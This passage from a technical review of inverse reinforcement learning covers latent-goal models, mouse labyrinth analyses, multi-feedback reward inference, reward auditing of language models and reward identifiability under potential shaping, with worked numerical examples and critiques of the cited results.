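The experts had also learned to maximise CVaR, so DistIRL started with roughly the right measure of risk. Wu and colleagues found that other measures worked too if they were similar enough to the expert's. They suggest that future work could learn the measure from the demonstrations. That would be harder, because an expert who avoids a variable reward may be strongly averse to a small variation or mildly averse to a large one.

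## What if the data come from several rewards?

IRL usually assumes that all the demonstrations come from experts with the same reward function. If half the experts in the two-state example want to be in A and half in B, and both groups visit A equally often, pooling their records hides both preferences, as the first section showed.

If one group is larger, the fitted reward favours the state that group prefers, but by a smaller margin than the group's own reward does. For example, if 80% of the experts want B, the pooled rate of switching out of A is 63.9%, and a single reward fitted to it makes B worth 0.57 more than A. In each expert's own reward, the difference is 1, in favour of either A or B. An agent that maximises the fitted reward always goes to B, which is wrong for the 20% of experts who want A.

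Pooling can even make experts appear to have a preference that none of them has. In long records with groups of equal size, the experts who want A spend 73.1% of their time there, so they make most of the visits to A. The pooled rate of switching is then 2 × 0.731 × 0.269 = 39.3% in both states. The log odds of staying are ln(0.607 / 0.393) = 0.43, which equals β times the difference between the Q-values. With β = 2, a reward that depends on the action can therefore fit the data by giving 0.22 more for "stay" than for "switch", as if the experts disliked moving.

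### A label that selects the reward

The remedy is a latent label z that selects the reward function, r(s, a, z). For the trajectory τ of one expert, the ELBO becomes

```
ELBO = E_q[ Σ_t log π(a_t | s_t, z) ]  −  KL( q(z | τ) || p(z) )
```

where π(a | s, z) is the policy that the reward r(s, a, z) produces. The label has to explain the expert's actions, so it carries information about what the expert wants.

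If the two rewards in the example are known, we can infer the label by counting steps. A step that ends in B is 2.72 times as likely for an expert who wants B as for one who wants A. Each such step adds 1 to the log odds of "wants B", and each step that ends in A subtracts 1. After four steps to B and one to A, the log odds are 3, a probability of 95.3%.

If the rewards are unknown too, the data must contain several steps by the same expert. If each expert contributes only one step, an equal mix of the two groups produces exactly the same data as experts with no preference. With two steps per expert, an expert from the mix ends both steps in the same state 60.7% of the time, compared with 50% for an expert with no preference.

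### PEMIRL: inferring the label from one demonstration

*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2019) introduces PEMIRL, which learns from a mixed set of demonstrations of related tasks, such as moving to different goals. The demonstrations don't have to be labeled by task. After training, PEMIRL infers the reward for a new task from a single demonstration.

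An encoder q(z | τ) maps a trajectory τ to a distribution over the label z, which can be a continuous vector. The reward f(s, a, z) and the learner's policy π(a | s, z) both take a sample of z from this distribution as input. PEMIRL trains the reward as adversarial IRL does, with the label as an extra input to the discriminator.

Nothing in the adversarial objective forces the reward to use the label, so PEMIRL adds a term for the mutual information between the label and the trajectories that the reward produces:

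```
I(z; τ) = E[ log p(z | τ) − log p(z) ]
```

The true posterior p(z | τ) is unavailable, so the encoder replaces it. The second term does not depend on the networks, which leaves

```
L_info = E[ log q(z | τ) ]
```

In practice, PEMIRL infers a label from an expert's demonstration, runs the learner's policy with that label, and measures how well the encoder can recover the label from the new trajectory. If the reward does not depend on the label, every label leads to the same behaviour and the encoder can do no better than chance. For one step out of A and two equally common labels, L_info is then log 0.5 = −0.693. If the labels select the two true rewards, L_info rises to −0.582.

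The term trains the reward as well as the encoder, by raising the reward of trajectories that make their label easy to recognise. This biases the learned reward towards strong preferences, which are easier to recognise than weak ones. Suppose we fit the two-state rewards by maximum likelihood to one-step demonstrations with known labels. Adding L_info at full weight would raise the predicted rate of moving to the preferred state from 73.1% to 91.5%. Yu and colleagues use a weight of 0.1 in all their experiments, which would give 75.2% here.

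PEMIRL was tested on four simulated tasks. Two were repeated with the changes that Fu and colleagues had used, which were moving the opening in a maze and disabling two legs of a four-legged robot. In the PEMIRL tests, the goal in the maze varies, and the robot has to walk forwards or backwards. The table shows average returns. In the changed environments, a new policy was trained on the reward that each method had inferred.

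| Method | Maze | Changed maze | Robot | Disabled robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial IRL, no label | −18.2 | −29.1 | 127.6 | −76.2 |
| Imitation with a label | −7.7 | −29.7 | 871.9 | −38.7 |
| PEMIRL | −7.4 | −9.0 | 846.2 | 152.6 |
| Expert | −5.2 | −5.4 | 968.8 | 331.2 |

When the dynamics stayed the same, an imitation method with a label did about as well as PEMIRL. The inferred reward made a difference only when the dynamics changed. PEMIRL's original policy scored −28.9 in the changed maze, so its success there came from retraining on the inferred reward. The maze is a harder test of inference than the walking robot. It had 100 goals for training and 30 for testing, whereas the robot had only two tasks, so the encoder just had to tell forwards from backwards.

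In a separate experiment on the changed maze, PEMIRL scored −14.1 with the mutual-information term and −39.2 without it. The score without the term is worse than that of adversarial IRL with no label. The −14.1 is also well below the −9.0 in the main results for the same task. The reported standard deviations are only about 1, so the scores may vary more between experiments than the standard deviations indicate.

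*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* (2025) extends the method to games with very many players, where the reward also depends on how the players are distributed across states.

### Variational preference learning: a label for each user

People can also reveal different rewards by comparing options. Developers of language models often train a reward model on people's choices between two responses, and they usually assume that everyone shares one reward. If half the users prefer detailed answers and half prefer short ones, the model gives both the same score.

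Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, give each user a latent vector z. The encoder of their method, VPL, takes several comparisons by the same user and outputs a Gaussian distribution over z. The decoder predicts the user's other choices:

```
P(user prefers x to y | z) = exp r(x, z) / ( exp r(x, z) + exp r(y, z) )
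```

Training maximises an ELBO on the user's choices. A new user only has to answer a few questions for the encoder to infer the z that personalises the reward.

The scale of the learned rewards varied greatly with z, which makes it hard to train a single policy for all users. Poddar and colleagues therefore replace an option's reward with the average probability that the user prefers that option to others in the data. This probability is always between 0 and 1, and using it improved the policies in simulated control tasks.

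The language-model experiments use simulated users built from UltraFeedback, a public data set that scores responses on several attributes. Each type of user chooses responses by one attribute, such as helpfulness or honesty. The table shows the share of choices that each reward model predicted correctly. The pets data set is synthetic and has two users, who agree on the best and worst of four animals but disagree on the order of the other two.

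| Data | One reward for everyone | VPL |
|---|---|---|
| Pets, all pairs | 94.9% | 100% |
| Pets, disputed pairs only | 63.3% | 100% |
| UltraFeedback, two user types | 49.8% | 74.8% |
| UltraFeedback, four user types | 53.5% | 61.5% |

These results come from models based on GPT-2. With two user types and the larger Llama 2 7B, VPL reached 76.4%, compared with 47.2% for a single reward.

The gains on UltraFeedback are larger than they would be on ordinary data, because Poddar and colleagues removed the pairs on which all users agreed. With two user types, a single reward was then unlikely to do better than random guessing. The pets data show how much this selection matters, since a single reward was right about 95% of the time on the full set. The simulated users were also unusually easy to tell apart, because each chose responses by one fixed attribute.

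VPL can use its uncertainty about z to ask for the comparisons that would reveal most about the user. In a simulated control task, this gave the same performance with half as many comparisons.

### Goals that change during a trajectory

One label per trajectory doesn't suit an agent whose goal changes along the way, such as a mouse that may look for water, drink, explore and then go home. We can model this with a separate label z_t for each step and a Markov chain that gives the probability of moving from one goal to the next. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues, 2023) uses such a chain. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea in a method called SWIRL, where the probability of moving to a new goal also depends on the current state,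 and the reward can depend on the last few states.

If we knew the goal at each step, we could fit each reward to its own steps. If we knew the rewards, we could infer the goals. Expectation-maximisation (EM) starts with a guess and alternates between the two. Its first half, the E-step, uses the forward-backward algorithm to infer the goals:

```
fwd_t(z) = π_z(a_t | s_t) · Σ_z' fwd_{t−1}(z') P(z | z', s_{t−1})
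bwd_t(z) = Σ_z' P(z' | z, s_t) π_z'(a_{t+1} | s_{t+1}) bwd_{t+1}(z')

w_t(z)   = fwd_t(z) · bwd_t(z) / Σ_z' fwd_t(z') · bwd_t(z')
```

Here π_z is the policy for goal z, and w_t(z) is the probability that z was active at step t. The forward pass starts from the prior over goals and combines the evidence up to step t. The backward pass starts from 1 at the last step and combines the evidence after t. The environment's transition probabilities are the same for every goal, so they cancel out of w_t(z). In maximum entropy IRL, the forward pass computes visits and the backward pass computes values instead.

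Suppose an expert wants either A or B, with equal probability at the start, and keeps its current goal with probability 0.9 at each step. The table gives the probability that it wanted B at the third step in each of two short records.

```
states reached     third step alone    with earlier steps    with all steps
B, B, A, B, B           0.269                0.572                0.829
B, B, A, A, A           0.269                0.572                0.269
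```

The forward pass can't distinguish the records, because they are identical up to the third step. The backward pass shows that the move to A was probably a mistake in the first record and the start of a new goal in the second.

The other half of EM, the M-step, refits each reward by maximising

```
Σ_t w_t(z) log π_z(a_t | s_t)
```

This is an ordinary IRL problem in which each step is weighted by w_t(z). In the second record, moves to B make up 66% of the total weight for "wants B", so B's advantage over A under this goal falls from 1 to 0.66. For "wants A", moves to A make up 75% of the weight, and A becomes worth 1.08 more than B. The M-step also updates the switching probabilities, and the next E-step uses the new values.

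EM maximises the same ELBO as a VAE. The E-step computes the exact posterior over goals, which closes the gap between the ELBO and the log evidence, so no encoder network is needed. With an exact M-step, a round of EM can't lower the likelihood, but EM can get stuck at a local optimum, so researchers often run it from several starting points. The labels are also arbitrary, so someone has to inspect each fitted reward to name it.

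### What these models found in mice

Several groups have analysed the same recordings of mice in a dark labyrinth with 127 nodes. Ten thirsty mice could enter it freely for seven hours and drink at one end point, at most once every 90 seconds. Ten other mice had not been deprived of water, and their labyrinth had no water port.

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, assume that goals fade in and out gradually. Their method, DIRL, describes the reward as a sum of fixed maps with changing weights:

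```
r_t(s) = Σ_k α_k(t) u_k(s)
```

Each map u_k assigns a reward to every location, and a prior favours weights α_k(t) that change slowly. For the thirsty mice, DIRL found a water map and a home map. The port was the most rewarding place at first, but home became more rewarding after about six seconds. For the other mice, DIRL found a home map and an "explore" map that rewarded many places away from the entrance. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling*, a 2025 paper, also infers reward weights that vary over time, but its method can calculate them only when the states are discrete.

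Zhu and colleagues found two similar goals in the thirsty mice and called them "thirsty" and "tired". Their model predicted held-out behaviour better than DIRL did, and they conclude that mice switch goals abruptly. However, in their simulated gridworld, their method beat DIRL even when both had only one goal. Part of its advantage may therefore come from how it solves the IRL problem, rather than from how it models switching.

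These two studies used about 200 short trajectories per group, selected for their similarity. Ke and colleagues divided the thirsty mice's recordings into 238 trajectories of 500 steps each. SWIRL recovered water, home and explore goals without being given the location of the port or the entrance. In explore mode, the recovered reward for a mouse at the port was 1.0 for leaving and 0.4 for staying, on a scale from 0 to 1. This fits the 90-second rule, under which waiting at the port brings no water for a while.

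*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) replaces the Markov chain with a recurrent neural network, so a change of goal can depend on everything the animal has done so far. The model, PRISM, had an average log-likelihood of −0.65 on held-out mouse data, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL.

This comparison probably favours PRISM, because the network that chooses the goal receives the current action as an input. Consider a two-state expert who flips a coin at every step to decide whether to stay or switch. No model can predict its actions with an average log-likelihood above −0.693. But when the expert is in A, the network can select the goal "wants B" if the action is "switch" and "wants A" if it is "stay". If the reported likelihood uses those goals, it rises to −0.313 with the original rewards and approaches 0 with stronger ones, although the model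 has not predicted any of the actions. Sheng and colleagues penalise rapid changes of goal in the labyrinth, which limits this effect but doesn't rule it out.

### How many goals are there?

More goals nearly always fit the training data better, so researchers choose the number by other means. One is the likelihood of held-out trajectories, which Ashwood and colleagues used to settle on two maps for the thirsty mice. Another is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

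```
BIC = (number of parameters) × ln(number of observations) − 2 × log-likelihood
```

The preferred model is the one with the lowest BIC. With 1,000 observations, each extra parameter has to raise the log-likelihood by at least 3.45 to lower the BIC. Zhu and colleagues used this criterion to choose a two-goal model for the labyrinth. In another experiment, where mice chose between two water spouts, the two-goal and three-goal models had similar BICs, and the researchers chose three goals because these were easier to interpret biologically.

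SWIRL's held-out likelihood levelled off beyond four goals, but Ke and colleagues report three because the fourth mainly split "explore" into two similar maps. PRISM's held-out likelihood kept rising up to six goals, the largest number tested, for both the mice and recordings of people operating a robot arm. On the robot data, four goals corresponded to approaching, grasping, carrying and idling, while further goals lasted too briefly to name. The likelihood may keep rising partly because more labels let PRISM's network pass on more information about the current action.

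Some Bayesian methods infer the number of goals with a prior that allows any number. Zhu and colleagues note that these methods often create redundant goals and switch rapidly between them. A later version adds a preference for keeping the same goal, but takes a lot of computation even for moderately sized problems.

### Switching goals or one richer reward?

Data from several rewards can sometimes look like data from one. The pooled two-state experts looked as if they had a small reward for staying put, and that reward also reproduces how often two successive steps end in the same state (60.7%). Longer records distinguish the two cases, because experts who only like staying put spend about half their time in each state, while each expert in the mix spends 73.1% of its time in its favourite.

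No amount of passive observation can rule out a single reward if that reward can depend on the whole history. Given everything an expert with changing goals has done so far, each possible next action has some probability. These probabilities form a history-dependent policy, and the logarithm of any policy is a reward that explains it. The likelihood can therefore favour a model that switches between rewards over a particular simpler reward, but not over every possible single reward.

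For example, a mouse that drinks at the water port and then leaves may have changed its goal, or it may have one constant reward for arriving at the port but not for staying there. SWIRL allows both explanations, since its rewards can depend on previous locations. Longer histories improved its predictions in the labyrinth, up to the maximum of four locations that Ke and colleagues tried. But their single-reward baseline depended only on the current state and action. A single reward with the same memory as SWIRL would have shown more clearly how much the switching adds. Memory makes such models computationally demanding, because tracking pairs of locations already turns 127 states into 16,129.

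SWIRL used five goals to model recordings of mice moving without explicit reward. The rewards for these goals had correlations of 0.04 to 0.48 with dopamine levels, averaging 0.27. Wu and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.3 in the same recordings using a single reward that varies randomly but does not switch between goals. The data preparation differed between the two analyses, but the dopamine measurements give no clear reason to prefer a model that switches goals.

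An experiment could distinguish the explanations better than more recordings would. The water map was absent in the mice that weren't thirsty, but they had no water port either, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of thirst. One could let some mice drink just before they enter a labyrinth with a port. If the goal depends on thirst, these mice should start by exploring or going home. If the reward is fixed and depends only on the last few locations, drinking beforehand should not change their behavior.

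## Can the same encoder learn from comparisons, ratings and text?

People can reveal what they want without demonstrating it. They can choose the better of two attempts, give an attempt a score, or stop a robot that is doing badly. All of these responses are evidence about the same reward function R, and Bayes' rule combines them by multiplication:

```
P(R | evidence) ∝ P(R) × P(demonstrations | R) × P(comparisons | R) × P(ratings | R) × ...
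```

Each kind of evidence needs its own likelihood, so in VAE terms there is one latent variable with several decoders.

### Four likelihoods

*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) extends AVRIL from demonstrations to four kinds of feedback. It keeps the Boltzmann formula for demonstrations. For comparisons, it uses the Bradley–Terry model, which VPL also uses to predict users' choices. In this model, the probability of preferring a trajectory τ is proportional to exp(β R(τ)), where R(τ) is the trajectory's return.

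In the two-state example, one short trajectory passes through A, B, B and another through A, A, A. If B gives a reward of 1, their returns are 0.75 and 0. If A gives a reward of 1, they are 1 and 1.75. With β = 2, a person prefers the first trajectory with probability 0.818 if B is rewarded and 0.182 if A is rewarded.

A rating only places the return between two cutpoints c, which need not be evenly spaced:

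```
P(rating k | τ, R) = F( c_k − R(τ) ) − F( c_{k−1} − R(τ) ),    F(x) = 1 / ( 1 + exp(−x) )
```

Suppose the ratings are "bad", "fair" and "good", with cutpoints at 0.5 and 1.5. The trajectory A, A, A is rated "bad" with probability 0.622 if B is rewarded and 0.223 if A is rewarded. The probabilities of "fair" are 0.195 and 0.215, so a "fair" rating is almost no evidence about which one is rewarded.

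The likelihood for stops assumes a supervisor who loses patience as the agent's mistakes add up. The cost of a mistake is the gap between the best Q-value and that of the chosen action:

```
cost_t = max_b Q*(s_t, b) − Q*(s_t, a_t)

P(stop at step t | no stop before) = 1 − exp( −λ Σ_{i≤t} ρ^(t−i) cost_i )
```

A larger λ means a stricter supervisor, and a smaller ρ means one who forgets old mistakes sooner. Let λ = 1 and ρ = 0.5, and suppose the agent keeps staying in A. If B gives the reward, each step loses 0.5, and the probability of a stop is 0.393 at the first step and 0.528 at the second. If A gives the reward, staying is optimal and the probability of a stop is always 0. A single stop therefore rules out A as the source of the reward, which would be a serious error if the supervisor had stopped the agent for some other reason. The absence of a stop is also evidence. After two uninterrupted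 steps in A, the probability that B gives the reward falls from 0.5 to 0.223.

One switch out of A, one preference for the sequence A, B, B and one "bad" rating for the sequence A, A, A together give odds of 2.72 × 4.48 × 2.80 = 34 to 1 that B gives the reward.

### One encoder and one objective

MAVRL's encoder maps a state, or a state and an action, to a Gaussian distribution over the reward. As in AVRIL, a Q-network learns alongside it. Training maximises

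```
Σ over feedback types   E_q[ log P(feedback | R, Q) ]
    − λ_KL · KL( q(R) || p(R) )
    + λ_TD · log q( Q(s, a) − γ Q(s', a') )
```

The last line is AVRIL's link term, which Baur and colleagues call the temporal-difference term. For comparisons and ratings, MAVRL adds up sampled rewards along each trajectory, so these data train the encoder directly, as in an ordinary VAE. The likelihoods for demonstrations and stops use the Q-network instead, so these data affect the encoder only through the link term. Baur and colleagues note that demonstrations and stops need a λ_TD above zero.

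The feedback types do not need to be weighted against one another, because each likelihood already determines how much a response counts. The KL and temporal-difference terms still have weights, which Baur and colleagues tuned for every combination of feedback and environment. The objective is strictly an ELBO only if the KL weight is 1 and the temporal-difference weight is 0.

The noise parameters also largely determine how much each type of feedback affects the inferred reward, as weights otherwise would. The comparison above adds 1.5 to the log odds that B gives a reward at β = 2, and would add 3 at β = 4. In MAVRL's main experiments, simulated people responded according to the method's own likelihoods, and the method was given the correct noise parameters, as in QVIRL's tests.

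The objective, as Baur and colleagues write it, also averages the log-likelihood within each feedback type. One demonstration then counts as much as 64 comparisons together, whereas Bayes' rule would sum the log-likelihood over every response. Their list of tuned settings includes an option for importance weighting, which may correct this, but they don't explain it.

### Which combinations helped?

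The tests used three 10 by 10 grids and three control tasks. On the grids, MAVRL received one demonstration, 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stop signals. Using all four types of feedback therefore added data as well as variety, so Baur and colleagues repeated the test with a fixed total of 64 responses (256 for LunarLander), regardless of the number of types. Returns in the table are scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores 100.

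| Task | Best single type | All four | Best single type, equal budget | Best pair, equal budget | All four, equal budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with cliff | 84.1 | 100.0 | 61.6 | 99.1 | 61.9 |
| Grid with sparse reward | 95.0 | 100.0 | 70.0 | 88.2 | 52.9 |
| Grid with trap | 78.3 | 95.3 | 74.5 | 75.5 | 46.3 |
| Acrobot | 99.7 | 97.9 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| CartPole | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
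| LunarLander | 115.7 | 93.5 | 115.7 | 101.4 | 112.4 |

The choice of feedback types seems to matter more than their number. When given more data, all four types together beat the best single type by 5 to 17 points on the grids. With equal budgets, this advantage disappeared, and on two grids the full combination did much worse than comparisons alone. Demonstrations plus ratings were the best pair on the first two grids. This may be because, in maps of the inferred rewards, demonstrations left little uncertainty along the expert's route but a lot elsewhere, while ratings reliably located the goal.

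These scores are uncertain. The standard errors on the grids are often above 10 points. In the equal-budget test, Baur and colleagues also chose the settings using the return under the true reward, which a user would not know. On the cliff grid, demonstrations alone scored 80.4 in the main test with one demonstration, but 45.4 in the equal-budget test, which allowed more demonstrations.

Joint inference did clearly better than training a separate reward for each type and averaging them. The averaged reward scored 54.9 on the cliff grid and 47.3 on the trap grid. Joint inference was also about 30 times as fast as a sampler. But a policy can score 100 even when the reward it was trained on is inaccurate. On the cliff grid, the reward inferred from all four types had an EPIC distance of 0.48 from the true one. EPIC ignores differences in potential shaping and scale, and two unrelated rewards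 are about 0.71 apart.

Baur and colleagues then trained new policies on the same inferred rewards in changed environments. They made actions more random on two grids, changed the proportions of Acrobot's two-part arm, and added wind and stronger gravity to LunarLander. Rewards inferred from all four types of feedback generally worked better than rewards from one type or a cloned policy, although in LunarLander demonstrations alone worked better than all four together.

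The experiments also tested MAVRL on corrupted feedback. When comparisons, ratings or stops were much noisier than MAVRL assumed, or stops followed a different rule from the one it assumed, the full combination of feedback still scored 90 to 100 on the grids. Corrupted demonstrations lowered its score to between 38 and 73. The demonstrator had a β of 0.1, but MAVRL assumed 10. In the two-state example, this mismatch would make each demonstrated step change the log odds by 5 instead of 0.05, so a nearly random demonstration can outweigh a lot of good feedback.

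### Text as a decision process

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the text with that token added. From "The cat", the action "sat" always leads to "The cat sat". Because the state and action determine the next state, the next state adds no information about dynamics. CWAE-IRL's decoder would not need its code here, and all the evidence about the reward is in the choice of tokens.

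A language model's next-token scores can serve as soft Q-values, since exponentiating and normalising them gives the token probabilities. From this, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalist Reward Models* that a model trained only to predict the next token already contains a reward of the kind that offline IRL would infer. Applying IQ-Learn's formula for r to the scores can extract such a reward. It is as ambiguous as AVRIL's reward, for the same reason.

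*Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* applies AVRIL's objective to text in a method called AVA. Ordinary reward models score only the finished reply, but AVA's transformer outputs the mean and standard deviation of the reward for the text so far at every position, as well as a Q-value for each possible next token. For demonstrations, AVA's action term is the same as in supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to predict the demonstrated tokens. For comparisons, AVA also makes the rejected text less likely and trains the reward to be higher at the end of the preferred text than at the end of the rejected text.

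The data leave the intermediate rewards ambiguous. For example, without discounting, adding 1 when a reply reaches a certain opening and subtracting 1 when that reply ends is potential shaping, so it doesn't change which reply is best. The published tests do not check whether AVA's intermediate rewards identify the words that people liked or disliked.

In tests on whole texts with two small models, GPT-2 and BART, AVA gave the preferred text a higher reward in 61.8% to 74.8% of pairs, depending on the data and model. This was 0.01 to 5 percentage points better than the best baseline. When Llama 2 7B was trained to be harmless, the version trained with AVA's rewards won 9.2% of comparisons against the version trained with Bradley–Terry rewards, lost 9.1% and tied the rest. By the paper's own account, training the language model directly with AVA brought little improvement over direct preference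 optimisation (DPO), a common method that needs no separate reward model.

A version that learned only from preferred texts apparently beat the Bradley–Terry model in five of six tests. But in five of the six tests, its accuracies match those of a version that did use comparisons to the second decimal place. The two sets of results may come from the same runs, so this result needs checking.

### What was a language model trained to do?

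IRL can also treat the language model as the expert. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model to maximise a learned reward, with a penalty for departing from the original model. If κ is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result for a prompt x and reply y is

```
π_trained(y | x) ∝ π_original(y | x) · exp( R(x, y) / κ )
```

Suppose the original model chooses each of two replies half the time, and the trained model chooses the first 73.1% of the time. The first reply's reward is then higher by κ. If the original model had also chosen the first reply 73.1% of the time, the two rewards would be equal. The observer therefore needs outputs from both models. Most of this research treats the whole reply as one action, so there is no next state and no Bellman equation to solve.

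In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small models to avoid toxic language, using a known classifier as the reward. They then fitted a reward that scores the trained model's outputs above the original's by a margin. This recovered reward correctly classified 84% of test sentences for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. Retraining the smaller model on it cut the rate of toxic outputs from 12.4% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% when training on the classifier. For the larger model, training on the classifier only reduced the rate from 23.7% to 22.2%, so the 22.3% achieved with the recovered reward is weak evidence.

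Of the rewards saved after each of 60 rounds of training, eight for the smaller model classified about equally well, but some mainly penalised toxic text and others mainly rewarded clean text. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) represents this ambiguity with a posterior. Its reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the reply, and it fits a Gaussian distribution over the weights by maximising an ELBO. The likelihood is Bradley–Terry, with the trained model's output treated as preferred. The

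 method divides the data into five rounds and uses each round's posterior as the prior for the next.

The mean reward picked out the trained model's output in 75.2% of pairs for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 77.3% for an 8-billion-parameter one. In a second task, where the known reward was for helpfulness, it did so in 72.5% and 72.9% of pairs. Retraining the smaller model on the toxicity reward from any of rounds 2 to 5 reduced toxicity about as much as retraining it on the true reward. With the reward from round 1, the model avoided toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And".

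The evidence about uncertainty is weaker. Bou and colleagues measure ambiguity as the logarithm of the product of the weights' variances, which reached −897 for the smaller Llama model. That model has 2,048 text features, so the typical variance was exp(−897/2048) = 0.65. If each weight started with a variance of 1, most of the uncertainty remained. They also report a correlation of 0.989 between the reward's variance and a reply's distance from the training data, but in a linear model with standardised features, the variance grows with distance almost automatically.

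Their calibration figures are also inconsistent. The Brier score is the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities, and each wrong choice adds at least 0.25 before averaging. With 24.8% of choices wrong, the score must be at least 0.062, but the reported score is 0.053.

Another way to reduce ambiguity is to concentrate on difficult pairs. In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) require a larger margin when the current reward ranks a pair wrongly or nearly ties it. They report that this recovers a detoxification reward more accurately than standard IRL, and they prove that the extra constraints leave fewer possible rewards. However, the constraints may exclude the true reward, since two replies can be almost equally toxic.

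In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) obtained the closest match to known rewards. They trained Llama 2 7B on five different reward models, then trained a separate network to distinguish the trained model's reply from four replies by the original. The network's scores had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 with the true rewards. When they trained a new model on these scores, GPT-4 preferred its replies to those of the first trained model 45.8% to 49.2% of the time, where 50% means no difference. DPO came slightly closer to 50% (49.6%, compared with 48.1% in the same test) without producing a separate reward, so the correlations are better evidence than the matching behaviour that the network recovered the rewards.

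In all four studies, the researchers knew the objective and could choose prompts that would reveal it. For a model with an unknown objective, Joselowitz and colleagues suggest prompts that capture "the property of interest", which requires guessing what the objective might be.

A reward that separates two models' outputs may also be a poor guide to quality. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) fitted a reward on eight features of a reply, including helpfulness, harmlessness and length, to distinguish GPT-5.1's demonstrations from a smaller model's replies. When they compared one reply from each, the demonstration had the higher reward 83% of the time for replies to adults and 91% for replies to children. But when they used the reward to pick the best of 16 replies by the smaller model, a judge preferred that pick to a random one in only 58% of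 the cases that were not ties. They suggest that the 16 replies were often too similar for the choice to matter much.

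## When do the data determine the reward?

More demonstrations give a better estimate of the expert's behaviour, but many rewards may explain that behaviour equally well. To set aside estimation error, suppose the observer has unlimited data and so knows the expert's policy and the transition probabilities exactly. Suppose the observer also knows the discount factor and the rule by which the expert turns Q-values into choices. A reward is identifiable if these facts determine it, either uniquely or up to a stated set of changes.

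In a task that never ends, adding the same constant to every reward shifts all Q-values equally and changes no choice, so the data can at best determine the reward up to an additive constant.

### Potential shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward, leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The proof subtracts Φ(s) from both sides of the Bellman equation, then adds and subtracts γΦ(s') on the right:

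```
Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ R + γ max_a' Q*(s', a') ] − Φ(s)
                = E[ R + γ Φ(s') − Φ(s)  +  γ max_a' ( Q*(s', a') − Φ(s') ) ]
```

The second line is the Bellman equation for the shaped reward, with Q* − Φ in place of Q*. The Bellman equation has only one solution, so the new Q-values are Q* − Φ. Shaping therefore subtracts Φ(s) from the Q-value of every action in state s. This leaves the differences between those Q-values unchanged, so an optimal or Boltzmann-rational expert makes the same choices.

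In the two-state example, let Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 2:

| | A, stay | A, switch | B, stay | B, switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shaped reward | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Q* for the true reward | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Q* for the shaped reward | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |

The better action leads by 0.5 in every case, so an expert with β = 2 still moves to B, or stays there, 73.1% of the time. The shaped reward adds 1 for entering B and subtracts 2 one step later, a deduction worth 1 at the time of entry. If the agent instead received a bonus of 2 each time it entered B, with no later deduction, its best policy would be to move back and forth between the states. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known failures of hand-designed rewards to bonuses of this kind. They also show that, without further assumptions about the environment, any addition to the reward other than shaping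 of the form used here may change the optimal policy.

No demonstration in this environment can distinguish the two rewards in the table, so a Bayesian observer has to rely on the prior. With an independent standard normal prior on the four rewards, the density depends only on the sum of their squares. This sum is 2 for both rewards, so they are equally plausible. But another shaped version is more plausible than either under this prior. It gives −0.3 for staying and 0.1 for switching in A, and 0.3 for staying and −0.1 for switching in B. Its squares sum to 0.2, so it is about 2.5 times as plausible as the true reward. The false reward that AVRIL's penalty favoured, 0.25 for moving to B and −0.25 for moving to A, was also a shaped version.

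The choice between them matters when the environment changes. If switching out of A stops working, the shaped reward in the table still gives a reward of 1 for each failed attempt. An agent in B is then indifferent between staying and returning to A to keep trying. With Φ(B) = 3, it would leave B permanently.

### What different kinds of data leave open

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the full set of rewards that fit a maximum entropy expert, one who uses soft Q-values. For any policy π that gives every action some probability, and any function v of the state, exactly one reward produces both π as the policy and v as the soft value function:

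```
R(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s' P(s' | s, a) v(s')
```

Observing π puts no restriction on v. The two-state example has four unknown rewards, but the policy gives only two independent numbers because the two probabilities in each state add up to 1. This leaves v(A) and v(B) undetermined. Setting both to 0 gives the reward (log π)/β, which van der Laan and colleagues use when the dynamics stay the same. Setting v(A) = 1.313 and v(B) = 2.313 gives the true reward. Any two choices of v give rewards that differ by potential shaping.

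If the reward can also depend on the next state, even more remains open. Suppose that "switch" fails 20% of the time. We could raise the reward for a successful switch by 1 and lower the reward for a failed one by 4. The average change is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0, so the Q-values stay the same. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call this S'-redistribution. The rewards of impossible transitions can change freely, because they have no weight in the average. Skalse and colleagues compared what several kinds of data leave open when there is an unlimited amount of each:

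| Data | Changes to the reward that the data can't detect |
|---|---|
| Optimal policy, including all ties | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Boltzmann-rational or maximum causal entropy policy | Potential shaping and S'-redistribution |
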